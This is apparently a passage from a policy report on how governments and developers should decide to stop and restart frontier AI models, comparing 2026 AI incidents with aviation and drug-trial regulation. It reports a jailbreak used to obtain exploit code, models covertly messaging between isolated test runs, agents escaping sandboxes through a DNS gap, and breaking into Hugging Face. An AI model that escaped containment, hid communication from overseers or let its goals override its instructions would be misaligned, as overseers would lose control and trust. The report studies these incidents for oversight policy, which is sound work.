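Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The directive relied on export-control law, which lets the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology even inside the United States. Anthropic had to cut off access to its top models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

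The order left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company blocked access for all users.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

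Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that resist every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over one narrow technique would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

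Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. That is strong evidence that the technique added little, although Anthropic was testing its own product and couldn't know whether officials had other evidence.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It works in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

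Set against the eight parts of a decision trigger, the order looks like this:

| Part | The June order |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Apparently, a report of a jailbreak |
| Method of measurement | None made public |
| Threshold | None made public |
| Evidence standard | None made public |
| Decision-maker | The Commerce Department |
| Required action | Cut off all foreign nationals |
| Deadline | Immediately |
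| Condition for ending | None made public |

The government had the means to carry out a stop but lacked what it needed to justify one. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) similarly argued at the time that the government was able and willing to stop a frontier model but had no clear answer on what evidence should prompt it to intervene, or how the public would know that the decision was justified. The legal think tank LawAI took no side on whether the decision was wise but concluded that Congress urgently needs to pass a law.

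Acting quickly was defensible. At the costs used earlier, $1 billion for a needless halt and $100 billion for a missed danger, even a 2% chance that the technique gave the public Mythos 5's hacking skills would have justified stopping the model. But a suspicion that weak justifies a halt only until someone can check it. To find out whether the technique added anything, testers needed the Amazon report and access to a few other models. The check would probably have taken a few days, but the controls lasted 18 days.

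### Measuring a jailbreak

Governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
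- how easily other people can find it.

The June technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. That criterion is the most useful of the four for a stop decision, because shutting down a model achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if every new model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single jailbreak adds much to what is already available, even as the whole industry becomes more dangerous. A regulator could avoid this problem by also setting a fixed level of ability that no jailbreak may unlock, whatever other models can do.

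Adding the four scores together would be a mistake. A technique that worked only against one type of power-station controller would score low for breadth, but could be far worse than one that worked on everything but produced only textbook material.

Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how fast it responds to a jailbreak. It would begin deploying safeguards against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. The draft doesn't yet give a score at which a government should order a stop.

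### The stop criteria now proposed

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In addition to requiring a means of shutdown, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

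Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the power would apply in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. "Can cause catastrophic harm" is a broad condition by itself, since Mythos 5 arguably meets it in normal operation. In practice, the criterion for stopping would therefore be the agency's definition of an emergency.

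A company that lacked a kill switch would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order would face up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If half of that came from the model it was ordered to shut down, the company would lose less by paying the $20 million fine than by obeying. Defying a federal order has other consequences, but a fine linked to the model's revenue would be a better deterrent.

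Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, has a much narrower condition. The harm would have to exceed the threshold described earlier (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. No other agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

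Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the draft autocratic and said it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. TechSpot joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. The same joke could be made about any numerical threshold, and ordinary law would still apply to smaller harms. A more serious fault is that the draft attaches no probability to these figures. Suppose one model is almost certain to cause 40 deaths, and another has a 1% chance of causing 10,000. The first falls below the threshold, but whether the second exceeds it depends on how the judge reads "imminently" in the draft.

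The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's earlier position. The company's June policy framework would have let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if the risk was not imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei's November essay went further than both by extending the power to internal training. Meanwhile, a bipartisan Senate deal stalled partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a stronger power, "an ongoing injunction power", according to a report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*.

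On 18 November, California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar kill switch in 2024 and revived the idea in September (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The state's existing law, SB 53, does not grant this power, an omission that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

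The next day three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would give the federal government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections.

| Proposal | Condition | Who orders the stop | Action | Appeal |
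|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency involving a system that can cause catastrophic harm | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slow down or shut down | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three causes | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Block the release | The judge hears the case before the stop |
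| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Stop the model | Promises due process, details to follow |
| California's recommendations | Emergency | State government | Immediate shutdown | None reported |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the conditions in the Californian and SAFE AI proposals rely on judgement rather than measurement. The drafters could keep the general wording to cover unforeseen dangers and also list some events that always meet the conditions, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

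The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, lists critical safety incidents, but mainly for reporting. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) defines these incidents to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill's emergency authority applies only at the level of catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials could therefore receive an alarming report and be unable to use that authority.

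### Who has to go to court

Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court before the model stops, whereas the Senate draft described earlier would let the government block a model first and the company sue afterwards. Which is better depends on how quickly the harm would happen. If criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, a week of hearings gives them another week to do so. If the government is wrong, or is punishing a company it dislikes, a week offline does damage that a later court victory won't undo.

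American courts already have a way to deal with this. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An emergency stop for AI could follow the same pattern and demand more evidence the longer it lasts. With illustrative numbers, a clause might read:

> If the agency has written evidence that a model in use gives the public an ability listed in the schedule, or has acted outside its developer's control, the duty officer may suspend the affected functions for 72 hours. The officer shall give the developer the evidence within 6 hours. An approved laboratory shall test the claim before the 72 hours end. If the laboratory confirms the claim, or the developer obstructs the test, the suspension continues for 14 days, during which the agency may ask a court to extend it. If the laboratory reaches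 no result, the officer may extend the suspension once, for 72 hours. Otherwise the suspension ends.

In June, this clause would have given Anthropic the Amazon report on the first night and a test result by Monday evening. Allowing only one extension limits the harm from a false alarm, but a model would come back online if its danger were too subtle to test within six days. For a possible loss of control, where the harm could be permanent, the suspension should probably last by default until a test clears the model.

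### Europe's power to recall a model

EU law already includes a power to recall AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model keeps it from new users, and recalling it also takes it away from people who already have it.

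A provider that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The June case also ended with commitments, though no procedure had been written for this. A provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision normally stays in force during the challenge.

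Article 93 oddly sets its vaguest condition for its most drastic action, a recall. The Commission must evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it requests measures to reduce a risk, but a request for a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would probably evaluate a model before requesting a recall, because a court would expect the stronger measure to be at least as well justified as the weaker one.

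It is unclear whether these powers cover a model that is still in research. By October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't apply to such tests. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies anyway.

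The lawyers' case rests on Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay in an isolated environment isn't obviously a real-world test, but it broke into real systems. The Act's introductory text gives the Commission a second argument. It exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. An internal model that writes much of the code for a public product might not qualify.

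Even if the Commission wins this argument, its recall power would be a poor fit for such models, because a company can't recall something it never put on the market. The Commission would have to rely on its power to request risk-reducing measures, and argue that these include pausing a test or a training run. A future law could avoid the dispute by letting the regulator suspend "any use or training" of a covered model, whether or not the model has been put on the market.

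### Stopping part of a service

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's November article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

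Stopping the whole service might have led to more deaths. By Waymo's analysis, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and most of its passengers would presumably have gone by ordinary car instead. Stopping only freeway driving kept most of that benefit, and it made sense because the known failures had happened on a type of road that is easy to define and avoid. But the same software drives in the city, and a car that mishandles a closed freeway might also mishandle a closed street, so the regulator still has to find out whether the cause is limited to freeways.

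The option of a partial stop also lets officials act on weaker evidence, but it raises the evidence needed for a complete stop. Suppose the costs are the same as for the June order, and that blocking only hacking-related requests would cost $20 million if it proved needless and would prevent 80% of the harm. Blocking those requests is then worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.025%. Shutting down the whole model becomes the better choice only above about 4.7%, compared with 1% when a shutdown is the only option.

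For a frontier model, the steps might be:

| Restriction | When it is enough | What stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Block one type of request, or send it to a weaker model | A jailbreak unlocks one ability | Everything else |
| Remove a tool, such as internet access | Agents misuse that tool | Conversation and other tools |
| Limit the model to vetted customers | Safeguards fail against public attackers | Service to known customers |
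| Close all outside access | Safeguards fail against everyone, or nobody knows the cause | Tests in an isolated environment |
| Stop internal use and training | The model acts outside its developer's control | Logs and saved copies, for investigators |

The 80% is the weak point in the calculation. Keeping a car off freeways prevents every freeway crash, but users may still find a way to jailbreak a tighter filter on hacking requests. A partial stop should therefore include a quick test of whether it works, with an automatic move to the next step if the test fails. The first three steps do little about a model that has tried to escape its developer's control, because the danger doesn't come from customers.

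A regulator's order works as written only if the developer has built the controls to carry it out. The June order was written as a partial stop but became a complete one because Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. Nationality was also a poor criterion, because a jailbreak works equally well for criminals of any nationality. A certification regime could require developers to show before release that they can cut off access by customer, country, tool and type of request.

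### Carrying out the order

A stop criterion should set time limits for detecting a problem and deciding to stop, as well as for the halt itself. Halting a training run is fairly simple, and OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for halting a research model's output is fast. In that time, 1,000 agents that each act every two seconds would still take 17,500 actions. The 35 seconds also start only when the order is given. If monitors take six hours to notice a problem and managers take two more to decide, the halt is about a thousandth of the total time.

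Stopping a model doesn't necessarily stop the programs it has started. An agent may have launched one on another company's server, where it can keep running without the model. A shutdown procedure therefore has to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, trace the programs it started and look for copies of the weights. The controls for these steps must run on systems that the model can't change. The company's shutdown switch won't affect a copy that has already left the company's computers.

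Bureau of AI calls an untested shutdown order a paper control. It recommends writing down who can disable each system, how long that takes and what else breaks, then rehearsing the shutdown live where possible. This seems to be the natural meaning of California's word "verified". A certification body could order an unannounced drill on a small part of the service every quarter and treat a slow shutdown like a failed safety test.

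Companies that use a suspended model also have to act, though they may reach it through a cloud provider or a product that doesn't name it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers in June to look for indirect connections, including software that automatically adopts the newest model and suppliers that might keep sending requests to a suspended one. It also warned that switching to another model may require its own review, because a business may have tested its process only with the original. Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8, remained available throughout, which must have helped customers who needed a replacement.

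The more people depend on a model, the harder it is to stop. If their dependence raises the cost of a needless halt from $1 billion to $10 billion, the chance of danger that justifies a halt rises from about 1% to 9%. A developer could make its model very hard to stop by selling it to enough hospitals and banks. Requiring a certified older model as a fallback would keep that cost down. The fallback would need enough computing capacity for all customers, or a list of which ones to serve first. Before connecting the model to anything critical, customers who can't tolerate any interruption should have to show that they can switch to the fallback.

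None of this works for published weights. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% obey an order to delete it, 1,000 working copies remain, and their owners probably include most of the people the order was meant to stop. Officials can ask download sites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop offering the model, which would at least make it harder for new users to find. They can also protect the likely targets. If the danger is that the model finds flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers can use the same model to find and fix the flaws, but officials would need to tell them before criminals discover what the model can do.

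## Restarting after a stop

The June order against Anthropic's models ended with commitments that nobody had specified when it began. Without a rule for restarting, a stop can continue after the reason for it is gone, or end when customers, investors or politicians lose patience.

Officials are also reluctant to order a stop that has no set end. If a halt costs $50 million a day, a needless one costs $1 billion over 20 days and $10 billion over 200. If missing a real danger costs $100 billion, as before, the longer halt raises the probability of danger needed to justify stopping from about 1% to about 9%. An official who thinks the chance of danger is 5% would therefore order the short halt but not the long one for the same model.

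### What the developer has to show

Before restarting, the developer should find the cause of the problem, show that the fix works, and pass the original test again with new test material. A named person should then authorise the restart in writing, and someone should monitor the model more closely for a time.

A developer can easily repair whatever broke last without fixing the cause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were passing messages between supposedly separate test runs through Artifactory, an internal service for storing software packages. Their changes to the service caused an outage on 4 July. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI wiped and rebuilt Artifactory, but the models had recreated their message board within days. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, describes the break-in at Hugging Face next. OpenAI concedes in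 its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, so an explanation of the cause should cover why nobody acted sooner.

Showing that a fix works is harder when the fault is rare. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, an unrepaired version would still complete 50 runs without misbehaving about 95% of the time. A better test is to recreate the conditions in which the old version failed, confirm that it still fails there, and then run the new version under the same conditions.

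Restarting should also require new tests alongside the original one, because the model passed the original before it failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July in which the company paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so the company built new tests from those failures. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a forum post, supports the pause and the fixes but questions whether the model had simply forgotten its instructions during long tasks. It argues that the model's goals overrode its instructions, and that this central problem remained. If so, the model could pass the new tests and still fail in other ways because of the same tendency.

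If nobody finds the cause, a regime could still allow a restart with a restriction that works whatever the cause was, such as removing the model's internet access. If the check shows that the alarm was false, there is nothing to fix and the model should return at once.

### Whether the bar should be higher than at the start

A stopped model has a worse record than a new one. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and the original test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and passes all the safe ones. A model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If an incident then occurs that is ten times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one, that chance returns to 10%, its level before the test. Passing the same test again may add almost no evidence of safety, since a dangerous model that passed once will probably pass again.

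So the developer needs more evidence than it did the first time to show the same level of risk. That seems a good reason to keep the acceptable risk unchanged and ask for stronger evidence. Lowering the acceptable risk as well would be hard to justify, because a repaired model does no more harm at a given level of risk than a new one.

Stricter criteria for restarting than for a first permission would give developers more reason to hide incidents. A company could also abandon the stopped model and apply for a first permission for a slightly altered copy, so the restart rule should cover any model that inherits the stopped model's weights or faulty safeguards.

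### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Its order kept the grounding in place pending further investigation and set no conditions for returning the aircraft to service. The agency did not propose conditions until August 2020. It took public comments for 45 days and issued the final version on 18 November 2020.

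| Condition | How Boeing and the airlines met it |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor must not set off MCAS | New software compares two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ too much |
| Pilots must be able to overcome MCAS | It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can counter it with the control column |
| Pilots must know when the sensors disagree | Boeing made the warning work on every aircraft |
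| Wires that control the tail must be far enough apart | Airlines rerouted them |
| Crews must know the new procedures | Boeing revised the flight manual, and pilots trained in simulators under programmes that the FAA approved |
| Each stored aircraft must work | Airlines tested its sensors and flew it without passengers |

The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months partly because the review found faults that hadn't caused the crashes. In June 2019 FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight computer could also push the nose down, and that recovering took too long. Boeing had to redesign the system so that two computers checked each other. A later audit found a problem with the wiring. A rule that ended the grounding as soon as Boeing had fixed MCAS would have put the aircraft back in service with both faults.

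Boeing kept forecasting an earlier return. In December 2019, FAA head Steve Dickson told the company's chief executive that its schedule was unrealistic. Published conditions for the return would probably have reduced this pressure, because people could have asked which conditions Boeing had met instead of when the aircraft would fly.

FAA pilots flew the modified Boeing 737 MAX over three days in the summer of 2020. In September, regulators from the United States, Canada, Europe and Brazil tried out the new training with airline crews of varying experience. FAA Administrator Steve Dickson took the training, flew the aircraft and then signed the order that ended the grounding. Afterwards the FAA inspected each newly built MAX itself, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing, and used satellite data to monitor the fleet.

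These conditions could cover only the faults that people had found. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft, and this time, from the start, it made their return depend on an inspection. It approved the inspection method within three weeks. A restart rule is much easier to write when an inspector can see whether the fault is there.

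### Clinical holds

American drug regulation has a restart procedure that doesn't depend on the fault. Under section 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA can order a clinical hold, which delays a planned drug trial or suspends a running one. When a running trial is on hold, researchers can't give the drug to new patients and must take existing patients off it, unless the FDA lets those patients continue for their own safety.

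Under the regulation, the FDA can stop an early trial if it exposes people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the researchers aren't qualified, if the information they receive about the drug is misleading or incomplete, or if the company hasn't provided enough information to assess the risks. The FDA can also stop a trial in a life-threatening disease if the trial excludes people because they could have children. For later trials, it can also act if the design clearly can't answer the trial's question.

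Missing information is thus a reason to stop, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. It must try to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a stop, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The FDA can give the order by telephone, but it must briefly state the reason and send a full written explanation within 30 days. The director of the responsible FDA division, or someone acting for the director, makes the decision.

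The company then corrects the faults and sends a complete response. The FDA has 30 days to reply in writing, either lifting the hold or explaining why it remains. If the agency misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. The company can appeal. If all its trials of a drug stay on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive.

This arrangement deals with both problems that make a stop unstable. The company knows which faults to correct and when to expect an answer, and the hold can't lapse just because officials are busy. Its weakness is that the 30 days start only when the company's response is "complete", meaning that it has answered every issue, so a disagreement about whether it has done so can delay the officials' reply.

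The procedure also allows a trial to restart when the cause is uncertain. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a participant in Britain developed a neurological illness. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA kept the American one on hold until 23 October. By then the agency had reportedly neither blamed the vaccine nor ruled out a link. The two countries' regulators were looking at the same illness, but they differed on how much evidence a restart needed, and the trials resumed about six weeks apart. The American rule is worded too generally to prevent such differences.

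### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company made its first pause because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Right after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release.

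The company resumed work in stages. It quickly restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then decided task by task what else could restart. Work involving Astra had to meet the strictest security requirements, and safety research moved to the new environments first. On 18 August, much of the Astra work was still paused, and the largest planned training run remained on hold while smaller runs provided evidence about the model's behaviour. This order was sensible because each step could reveal a problem before the next one increased the risk.

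OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a regime that requires extra monitoring after a restart should specify when that requirement ends. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the extended monitoring came with a new rule requiring staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

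That rule is precise, but OpenAI published nothing comparable for restarting. It stopped before confirming that Astra was at the Critical level, which was earlier than its Preparedness Framework, in force since April 2025, required. But the framework did not define when the risks were low enough to continue, and in its August announcement OpenAI asked for "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" without specifying how much. By then the company was describing the two-week pause in the past tense. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

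The announcement doesn't name whoever approved the restart, though the framework assigns such decisions to senior management. Nobody outside the company had the power to refuse it. OpenAI's competitors continued during its pause, and Axios reports Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause.

### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

A month later, another model got out of a training environment that was supposed to have no live internet connection. The model was an agent training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

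日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected the escape within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Under the August rule, staff should have paused it well over an hour earlier unless they had shown that the alert was false. The August security requirements were also supposed to prevent any single failure from opening a route to the internet. OpenAI had said it was still introducing them, so the escape may show an unfinished fix more than a bad one, but in either case training had restarted before the fix worked everywhere.

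This time OpenAI stated its conditions for restarting while the pause was still in force. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's promise to wait until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done additional red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. The first condition is good because testers can check it by trying the same route again. OpenAI could have met the second just by running the tests, whatever they found.

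As with the 737 MAX, looking beyond the original fault at OpenAI turned up others. The company had kept a few network connections for measurement, logging and checking identities. Its red-teaming agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave limited access to the internet, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI patched its software, tightened the network limits, told its suppliers and added blocks in two independent layers.

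OpenAI published its call for structured safety documents on 28 September, three days before the pause ended and too late to serve as a criterion set beforehand. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which explains the new defences, has the same date, so an outsider who doubted the repair would have had no chance to object before training resumed.

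OpenAI is now continuing frontier training offline until it considers its safeguards sufficient. This is a stronger protection than the August measures, and it works regardless of why a model tries to escape. But OpenAI still decides when to reconnect its models, without a published criterion.

### A restart clause

A certification regime could combine the FDA's deadlines with the FAA's demand for a tested repair. With illustrative numbers, the rule might read:

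> To end a suspension, the developer must report the cause, explain why earlier checks missed it, and supply a test that reproduces the failure in the suspended version. An approved laboratory must put the repaired version through that test and the original certification tests, using new material. It must also spend 200 hours looking for other routes to the same harm. The director of the certification body may allow a restart only if the repaired version passes every test and the developer has closed every route found. The director must reply in writing within 10 days of receiving the results, with reasons for any refusal. If the reply is late, the suspension continues, but the developer may ask an appeal panel to decide within 5 days. For 90 days after a restart, the laboratory must repeat the tests every two weeks, and the suspension resumes if the failure recurs. If the laboratory finds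 that the original alarm was false, the suspension ends within 24 hours.

In September this rule would have turned OpenAI's promise of more red-teaming into a condition for restarting. Training could not have resumed until every route the laboratory had found was closed and someone outside the company had agreed. But searching, repairing and waiting for a reply could easily take longer than OpenAI's 11 days, and a laboratory that kept finding small flaws could hold up a restart for months. The director could shorten the wait by allowing low-risk work to restart first, as OpenAI did in August, while the largest training runs stayed on hold.

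## Who applies the criteria

During its September pause, OpenAI wrote the conditions for restarting, tested its own repairs and decided they were good enough. Anyone who disagreed had nobody to appeal to. Setting thresholds, measuring, deciding and hearing appeals are separate jobs, and a certification regime can give them to different bodies.

In American aviation, roughly speaking, the FAA sets the standards and decides who may fly, while manufacturers do most of the measuring. In an emergency, the FAA can suspend a certificate immediately. The holder can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, and has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency. The board must rule on that challenge within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. An AI developer suing in an ordinary court could wait far longer for a decision.

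The candidates for these jobs in AI have different strengths:

| Body | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Minutes | None | To its board and owners, and to courts after harm |
| Private auditor | Sees what its contract allows | Weeks | Depends on who chooses and pays it | To its clients, and to a regulator if one registers it |
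| Government agency | Has classified information but few specialists | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | Strong against companies, weaker against politicians | To the legislature and the courts |
| Court | Relies on what the parties present | Days if urgent, otherwise months or years | Strongest | Through published reasons and higher courts |

A developer should always be free to stop its own model, since nobody can do it faster. But it is poorly suited to decide whether the model may continue, because it profits if the answer is yes. An agency is better suited to make that decision, with a court or a specialist board to hear appeals.

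People disagree most about who should set the thresholds. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. Ziosi and co-authors defend this division partly because the companies hold much of the expertise. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked for a law to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They wrote that the companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and called for compulsory, independent audits.

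The coalition has the better argument on thresholds. A company may know best what a test score means, but a threshold also determines how much risk other people have to bear, and expertise in AI does not give anyone the right to decide that.

An agency would still need experts, who are scarce and change employers often. By the time *Trust but Verify* was published, one person who worked on it had moved to the California office that receives incident reports, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers had moved to OpenAI. A regime that rejected everyone with ties to industry would struggle to hire competent staff. It could instead publish those ties and keep staff out of decisions about their recent employers.

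### Boeing's authority to check its own aircraft

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. Under the scheme in force when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company selected and managed these employees. An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the aircraft's certification in 2019 found about 1,500 people at Boeing doing this work and an FAA office of about 45 people overseeing them.

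The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, raising the limit on how far it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change.

A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

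A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favorable to the FAA. It found that the agency had followed its procedures, called delegation effective and recommended keeping it. The three inquiries conflict less than they appear to, because an agency can follow its procedures correctly and still lose track of an aircraft if those procedures let it delegate the measuring without hearing about important changes.

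In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves the individual employees to whom it delegates work, and a manager who interferes with that work breaks the law. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

An AI regulator will probably have to delegate measurement too, because developers run thousands of tests on models that change every week. Boeing's case suggests that the regulator should repeat some tests itself, developers should report any change that invalidates an earlier assumption, and the people who sign the results shouldn't depend on the product's managers for their pay.

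### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Hiring an outside auditor does not by itself ensure independence. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these plants for two years. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%.

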